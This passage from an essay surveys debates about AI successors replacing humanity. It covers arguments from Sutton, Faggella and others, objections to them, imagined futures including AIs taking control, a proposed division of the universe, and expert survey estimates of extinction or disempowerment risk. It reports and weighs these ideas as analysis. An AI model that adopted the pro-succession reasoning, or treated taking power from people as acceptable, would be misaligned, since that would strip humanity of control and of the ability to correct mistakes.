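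*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs, argues from this uncertainty that an AI about to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more, and may discover a reason to have kept biological life. Suppose the AI sees a one in a million chance that living people will turn out to be worth a thousandth of everything it could achieve. The expected gain from keeping them is then a billionth of the total, which is close to the most it might give up by sparing them. Even if that were enough for the AI to spare people at first, it could lose this reason as it learned more.

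### The case for successors

Some people think that AI successors would be a good outcome even if they replaced humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and compared them to offspring who inherit human culture and go further than their parents could. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, makes a fuller argument in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

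1. No government or organisation can make humanity follow a single plan.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. His first premise is that there is no global consensus on how the world should be run. This is true today but need not stay true, and agreement among a few governments might be enough if they controlled the supply of advanced chips. His last premise is that the most intelligent agents will eventually gain power. This is plausible for very large differences in intelligence, though the cleverest people rarely rule. Since the conclusion allows for augmented humans, it also leaves open whether our own descendants would be in charge.

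Sutton gives reasons to welcome succession that don't depend on its being inevitable. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building new ones would mean they had succeeded. He also sees designed beings as a great new stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Animals reproduce without knowing how they work, whereas designers can understand and deliberately change what they make. This account of design doesn't fit current AI very well, since developers train neural networks whose workings they mostly can't interpret. In *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to embrace the change with courage and pride.

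The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though Nazis were human. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. This argument is stronger than the one from cosmic history because it doesn't depend on what stage the universe has reached. Permanent human control could be a terrible wrong if AIs have feelings or interests.

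Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company, wants people to build a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he defines this as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a result, moral value. The claim that moral value follows from the other traits needs an argument, because a system could be better than people at surviving without being more valuable. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets a clearer condition, consciousness, in *Martin Rees*, an interview with Faggella. The episode's title sums up his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

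The futurist John Smart and Clément Vidal, whose thermoethics was discussed earlier, go further and claim that ethics grows with networked intelligence. Minds in a network depend on one another, so those that cheat or attack lose partners. If this is right, highly connected AIs should treat others better than people do. But cooperation may extend only to those who have something to offer. The merchants and insurers behind the Atlantic slave trade formed a sophisticated network and dealt reliably with one another, while the people they enslaved had no say in it. A network of AIs might exclude humans in the same way.

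### Objections to successors

*Alignment and succession*, an essay against these views, separates two claims that people often combine. The first is that AIs should steer the future. The second is that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be at least as good as one with people in it. Someone who wants a benevolent AI to govern happy humans could accept the first claim and reject the second.

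The essay also criticises complexity as a fundamental value, because the usual measures are highest for things like random noise. Faggella avoids this by using his own word for what matters, "potentia", but without an exact measure nobody can check what its maximum would look like. One reader defended a version in which life becomes more complex while respecting people as individuals. That is more attractive, but mainly because of the respect for individuals.

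A further objection is that complexity may have no value without anyone to experience it. A mathematician who finds a proof beautiful has some evidence that the experience of understanding it is valuable. *Alignment and succession* points out that this is no evidence that the proof would matter in a universe with nobody to appreciate it. Similarly, people's enjoyment of intricate music and wildlife doesn't show that intricate structures would be worth having if no one were conscious.

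AI successors might well lack consciousness. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander considers the possibility that only a few kinds of useful information processing are conscious. Competition could then produce AIs that outperform people and feel nothing. He is also unsure whether a society of AIs would contain distinct individuals, or whether AIs would make music, since music may be an accidental result of how human brains work.

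A universe full of suffering could be worse than an unconscious one. If miserable minds produced more complexity than happy ones, a complexity maximiser would create the miserable ones, and each would make the world worse. Human control could also cause suffering on this scale if people made trillions of conscious AIs work in misery.

Some people object to being replaced even by happy successors. *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total value. It compares human evolution from an ape ancestor with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The llamas might be better by some neutral standard, but the chimpanzees would still have lost their future.

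*Alignment and succession* makes a similar point by imagining an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants. The plants beat real ones on every feature the forest's admirers can list, but the admirers still want the real forest. One reader replied that a good replacement needn't be plastic, and described a forest with trees as large as redwoods, glowing mushrooms and bears that never attack people, which would be worth building somewhere. The reader also noted that if people may defend their own kind without justifying it in neutral terms, AIs may do the same. Both points have some force. An attachment to humanity gives people a good reason to resist being replaced, but it doesn't show that the lives of AIs would matter less.

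### Four imagined futures

A galaxy of non-conscious machines solving ever harder equations would have enormous logical depth. It would be a triumph to anyone who values depth alone, but worthless to anyone who thinks that only conscious beings matter. The machines would meet Faggella's definition, as TechTarget reports it, but not Rees's condition.

Many supporters of successors seem to want someone to enjoy the result. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* complains that they treat humanity as expendable while assuming that conscious beings have an important role in the universe. The equation solvers are therefore a better objection to valuing only complexity than to supporting successors in general. A supporter could say that even a 1 per cent chance that the solvers are conscious matters when there are so many of them, but their number also gives more weight to the chance that they are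 suffering.

In the optimistic story on Astral Codex Ten, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that people can't follow, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. Most of the objections about consciousness and suffering then disappear, but it still matters how the AIs came to power. The post draws an analogy with an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Humans would be entitled to defend themselves even if the aliens were wiser and happier. On this view, it could be acceptable for AIs to inherit the universe peacefully, but wrong for them to take it by force. *Why I am not a successionist* would reject even a peaceful inheritance.

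Even people who strongly oppose building superintelligence now may eventually accept such successors. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in which Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hope that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, will one day fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Their dispute with the accelerationists is largely about whether today's methods would produce such minds.

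In the opposite case, a permanent human tyranny, one ruler uses obedient AIs to watch everyone and prevent any revolt, even after the ruler's death. Humans survive and a human made the decisions, but most people are miserable and can't change anything. Human control benefits only the ruler here, so anyone defending human control has to specify that people share it. Sutton remarks that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments, which is a fair reason not to assume that they would share it.

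*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports expert forecasts for the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Such governments would fall far short of a tyranny nobody could ever end, but AI could make them harder to remove.

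In the last future, AIs give everyone health, leisure and long lives but never let people change the world's direction. If pleasure is all that matters, this is close to ideal. *Alignment and succession* warns against relying on people's approval after the fact, since someone injected by others with enough fentanyl would also choose more of it. Many people now live good lives with little influence over world events, so each person might feel the loss of power only slightly, but humanity as a whole would lose the ability to correct a mistake. A strict complexity maximiser would end the arrangement as soon as it found a higher-scoring use for the resources that kept people comfortable.

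### Dividing the universe

Humans and AIs might be able to divide the universe between them. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a deal in which present human values govern nearby space while AIs use distant regions to create as much value as possible. The human share could include the whole Milky Way, which is only one of about four billion galaxies that probes travelling at close to the speed of light could reach.

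Both sides could gain from such a deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of taking everything in a fight. A complexity maximiser that values resources in proportion to their quantity would get half of its maximum on average. People who mainly want good lives and a future for their descendants would also get 50 per cent of what they want on average, but they might get 90 per cent from one galaxy. If people take that galaxy and the AI takes the rest, people get their 90 per cent and the AI gets almost all of its maximum.

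Moravec imagined a smaller version, in which the Earth would be a reserve for people who stayed human and anyone who wanted to become something else would have to leave. People with their own region might choose to keep it much as it is. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* predicts that even under a roughly democratic system, most people would want to live on Earth in their own bodies, so they would probably leave the Sun alone.

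The deal would be difficult to enforce, because once the AIs had secured distant space, they might become strong enough to take the human region too. A strict complexity maximiser would break its promise as soon as it stood to gain more than it lost. The deal could last if the AIs valued keeping promises, if other AIs punished those that broke them, or if defending a galaxy were much easier than attacking one. It could also be unacceptable to people who care about suffering wherever it occurs, because they could not check what happened in the other galaxies.

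| Future | Do people survive? | Who has authority? | Diversity | Can people reverse it? | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human control | Yes | People together | Depends on their choices | Yes, while control lasts | Depends on their choices |
| Unconscious equation solvers | No | AIs | Many structures, no experiences | No | None |
| Flourishing non-human minds | Perhaps | Mostly AIs | High | Probably not | High |
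| Permanent human tyranny | Yes | One person or group | Low | No | Low for most people |
| Comfortable people without power | Yes | AIs | Depends on the AIs | No | High while the AIs allow it |
| Divided universe | Yes | People nearby, AIs elsewhere | Potentially high | Only in the human region | Uncertain far away |

Of these futures, only the equation solvers future follows from maximising complexity, and only under some measures of complexity. The ranking of the others depends on how much weight someone gives each column. For example, a person who cares only about average happiness might prefer comfort without power to shared human control, while someone worried about moral mistakes would give more weight to reversibility.

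### How likely experts think the bad outcomes are

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

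AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 researchers who answered gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

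The wording leaves open whether some of the four futures count. Extinction clearly does, but researchers may disagree about whether comfortable people without power would be "severely disempowered". AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to doubts about the wording by noting that four versions of the question produced similar medians in 2023. The median was 10 per cent for the version that mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI and 5 per cent for the others. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking the question in this form itself promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse.

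Experts give lower probabilities when asked about deaths above a high threshold. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. A loss of control that killed no one would not count. The median expert said 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

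Estimates of risk are higher when less severe outcomes count as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave each of 18 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if society carried on as usual. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and people could recover from either.

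Individual researchers have gone higher or given shorter deadlines:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).
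- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, in an interview that SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent, though *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit.

Paul Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports no number from him. Such public statements are a poor guide to what most researchers think, because worried people have more reason to speak up. Selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5 per cent.

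The public is worried too. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the most advanced development. Neither figure is an estimate of the probability that humans will lose control of AI.

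None of these questions is about whether AI would maximise complexity or negentropy. A researcher who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment might have been thinking of a paperclip-making AI, an engineered virus or a war. If one in a hundred such disasters involved a complexity maximiser, that researcher's estimate would imply a 0.1 per cent chance of that outcome, but no published survey includes an estimate of that fraction.
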